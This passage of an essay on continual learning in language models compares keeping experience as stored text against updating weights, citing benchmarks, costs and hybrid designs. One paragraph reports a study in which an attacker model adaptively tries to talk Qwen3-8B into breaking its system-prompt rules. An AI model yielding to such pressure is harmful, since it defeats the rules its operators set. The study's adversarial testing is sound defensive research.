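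Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay, agrees with Patel that it matters but thinks training could supply it. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, could work the same way. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt sees both as differences of degree.

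Some researchers have founded companies to build an alternative to stored text. Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory updates, started Engram with Dan Biderman. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, she says the main limit on models' usefulness is now their ability to understand new and changing contexts, rather than their raw intelligence.

Patel hasn't changed his mind much. In 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. That December, again on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expected gradual progress and thought human-level learning was perhaps another five to ten years away. In August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still held that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people if it has to rely on written notes between sessions.

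### Skills that resist description

In the saxophone example, the next student gets only instructions, but a language model can be given the whole lesson. Patel's rewritten paragraphs are text, so a harness could save them and show them to the model at the start of the next essay. The office's worked examples of its shipping notation serve the same purpose.

So the first premise is more plausible for saved examples than for written lessons. Snorkel AI's benchmark supports this. It measures how much of the possible improvement a system gains from experience:

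gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with experience. A system that scores 0.40 when it starts fresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% when it kept its full history and 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% (plus or minus about nine points) with its full history and 7.8% with a notepad. But Mem0, which extracts notes automatically and searches them, matched the full history with GPT-5.4, so notes don't always do worse.

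Some experience never becomes text. A human editor who hears a joke fall flat or sees a guest look uncomfortable may make a cut without being able to explain why. A model that can process sound and video could keep the recording, but that takes far more space than a transcript. Patel's doubt is therefore strongest outside programming. In programming, as he told Amodei, the codebase already serves as a written memory.

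### Knowledge nobody thinks to look up

Patel also describes Claude Code undoing an optimisation that they had worked out together, because the reason for it was lost in compaction. A searchable transcript might not have helped, since the agent saw code that seemed to need changing and had no reason to search for an explanation. The office's rule about deletions raises the same difficulty.

Amodei proposes a longer context, which avoids the search by including everything. He calls this an engineering problem of training on longer texts and finding room for the key-value cache. Another answer is that models are getting better at using notes. *When Memories Get Good* describes a note about apples that Claude ignores when it's irrelevant, while Kimi K2.5 always mentions it. This shows progress in ignoring irrelevant notes, but it doesn't show that a model will recognise when it needs a note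 it hasn't seen.

Training doesn't fully solve the problem of recall either, since models fail to recall many facts that their weights encode. But it can instil a habit, such as checking why code exists before changing it, that the model then follows without needing a note.

### The same tasks, with text and with training

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, directly compared stored text with learning in the weights. They gave Qwen3.5-9B four series of related tasks, 109 tasks in all: repairing one software library, managing files through simulated apps, taking measurements in a text-based laboratory, and correcting queries to one database. The model made 16 attempts at a time. Its score included only attempts made before it had learned anything from the current task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

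One version kept transcripts of successful attempts in the context. Another used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, to train a small set of added weights, making better-than-average attempts more likely. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Method | Code | Files | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
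| Weight updates | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Transcripts in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Text clearly did better than training alone on three of the four series. The extra 2.2 points from using both could be chance, but adding GRPO raised the mean under all four rules tried for choosing transcripts.

In the logs, the model with transcripts almost stopped looking up how the apps worked, because it could see what had worked before. But on the database tasks, it also submitted answers without running a test query more often. When GRPO was added, the model ran test queries again and still made few unnecessary lookups elsewhere. Transcripts and GRPO might complement each other because the transcripts seem to have supplied knowledge of the environment, while training improved how the model used it.

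Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found the opposite ranking on a different kind of task. Another model tried to talk Qwen3-8B into breaking complicated rules in its system prompt, and adapted its attacks as Qwen3-8B improved. Without training, Qwen3-8B followed the rules 27.2% of the time. It followed them 24.1% of the time with examples from earlier scenarios in its context, and 75.2% of the time with weight updates. The rules were already in its context, so perhaps it lacked the disposition to follow them under pressure, and adding examples didn't change that.

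That result came from self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra feedback. In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, a version of this method slightly lowered the average when used alone. The training method evidently matters as much as the choice between text and weights.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods using Qwen3-8B. One test covered facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the system prompt, learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 out of 1. That score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 with a form of self-distillation.

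When the model instead studied three unrelated subjects in turn, self-distillation finished at or above its starting level in all of them. GEPA lost almost all its gains in finance after the switch to biology. That is partly because the experiment carried a single evolving prompt from one subject to the next. In practice, a developer could save the finance prompt and load it for finance questions.

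Storing more experience doesn't necessarily keep improving results. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini scored 18 with no memory, 51 with 16 summarised records of past attempts, 44 with 64 records and 47 with all of them. Patel could fairly reply that a good editor, by contrast, keeps improving for months.

Training also has difficulty with small amounts of experience. In June 2026 Patel pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. A job provides only a few examples of most things, and models learn best from a few examples when those examples are in context. Amodei explains the gap in a similar way, saying that training needs vastly more data than a person does, but a trained model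 adapts quickly to what it reads.

These comparisons of stored text with training all used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Snorkel AI tested much stronger models, but it did not test any system that updates its weights. The evidence for the third premise is therefore weakest for the models people would most want to use.

### The cost of rereading

An assistant that reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day would have a history of 15 million tokens after 500 working days. At Claude Fable 5's price for cached input, $1 per million tokens, including the full history in each call would cost $15, or $600 for a task with 40 calls, if a context window that long existed at the same rate per token. Even for a small model like Llama 3.1 8B, the key-value cache for that history would take up about 2 terabytes.

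A system can avoid this by loading only part of the history. Farhat and Desmond (2026), in *Decoupling Memory from Context*, store strategies in a graph and retrieve only the part relevant to each question, so the amount of text loaded stays the same as the store grows. But the system must then find the right part, which brings back the difficulty with the second premise. It's much easier to satisfy either premise alone, by loading everything or by loading very little, than to satisfy both.

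Training moves the cost elsewhere. The system that Fallah and colleagues built used one high-end processor for answering and another for training.

### Why not update the weights every night?

The usual objection to learning in the weights is that models forget what they learned earlier, which fine-tuning experiments have shown many times. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has founded a company to build continually learning agents, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives his claim some support. When training mixed old material with new, a model kept 84.8% of what it had learned from its first task after five later updates, compared with 19.3% without the old material. But it still recalled only 31.0% of 3,000 facts taught in sequence, about half as many as when it learned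 them all at once.

Patel expects enormous gains from models that combine what all their copies learn across the economy, which is the main attraction of learning in the weights. But the same merging could compromise privacy by carrying one office's contract number into a model that its competitor uses. Keeping separate weights for each customer would prevent this, but would also prevent the combined learning.

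The office could also no longer open a file to see what the assistant had learned, or delete one line from it. *In-Cell Learning* offers a partial remedy. Companies often release models with rounded weights, and the method keeps each change small enough that rounding again restores the released weights. The office could then undo all the learning at once, but it couldn't delete one fact and keep the rest.

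Updating the weights also complicates testing. Stephanie Chan, in her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), warned that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that doesn't change. A developer that updated separate weights nightly for 1,000 customers would produce 365,000 versions a year. Patel makes a similar point about safety regulation, which assumes that training ends before deployment. Notes can change a model's behaviour too, so a model with fixed weights isn't fully tested either, but an administrator can remove the notes and get back the model that the developer tested.

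These drawbacks are mainly a reason to avoid frequent weight updates. *Position* (2026) argues for combining both kinds of learning by keeping most new experience in an outside memory and updating the weights only occasionally.

### Designs between text and weights

Several designs try to avoid both rereading the text and retraining the whole model. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues trained a second network to read a document and produce a small set of add-on weights for a language model. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context. On a test that hides one piece of information in a long text, accuracy was nearly perfect for texts more than four times as long as the model's context window. However, finding one planted item is an easy test and doesn't show that the add-on keeps every number in a contract. The developer can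 easily delete the document's contents by discarding the add-on.

Training a cache changes the key-value cache and leaves the model's weights fixed. In *Cartridges* (2025), Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues started with a much smaller cache than reading the text would produce. They trained its numbers on conversations about the text, which the model itself had generated, until a model using the cache answered like one that had the full text. The trained cache matched ordinary reading on long-document tests and used 38.6 times less memory. At that rate, the 13-gigabyte cache for 100,000 tokens would shrink to about a third of a gigabyte. The training is only worthwhile for text that many people will ask about. In the eight-method comparison, trained caches stayed stable but didn't improve the model's knowledge of changed facts.

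Test-time training updates some weights while the model reads. In TTT-E2E, the model attends directly only to recent text and takes small training steps on the rest, so older text is stored as changes to the weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) reported that a 3-billion-parameter model of this kind predicted long texts about as well as one with full attention, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. But full attention was far better at retrieving an exact detail, so this would be a poor way to store the contract number. Another version, In-place TTT, discards its changes after each input, so it can't build up experience over a series of tasks.

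A lookup table adds storage inside the model without adding much computation. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Zeng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University used the last two or three tokens to select rows from a large table, then added the stored numbers to the model's internal vectors. A 27-billion-parameter model with such a table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than a model of the same size that used as much computation. The table is filled during pretraining, so the model doesn't yet learn new facts during use. A developer could in principle update individual rows later, as with Lin's memory slots, but each row belongs to a short phrase rather than a fact. Editing rows to record one product launch could therefore change how the model processes every other text that contains the same words.
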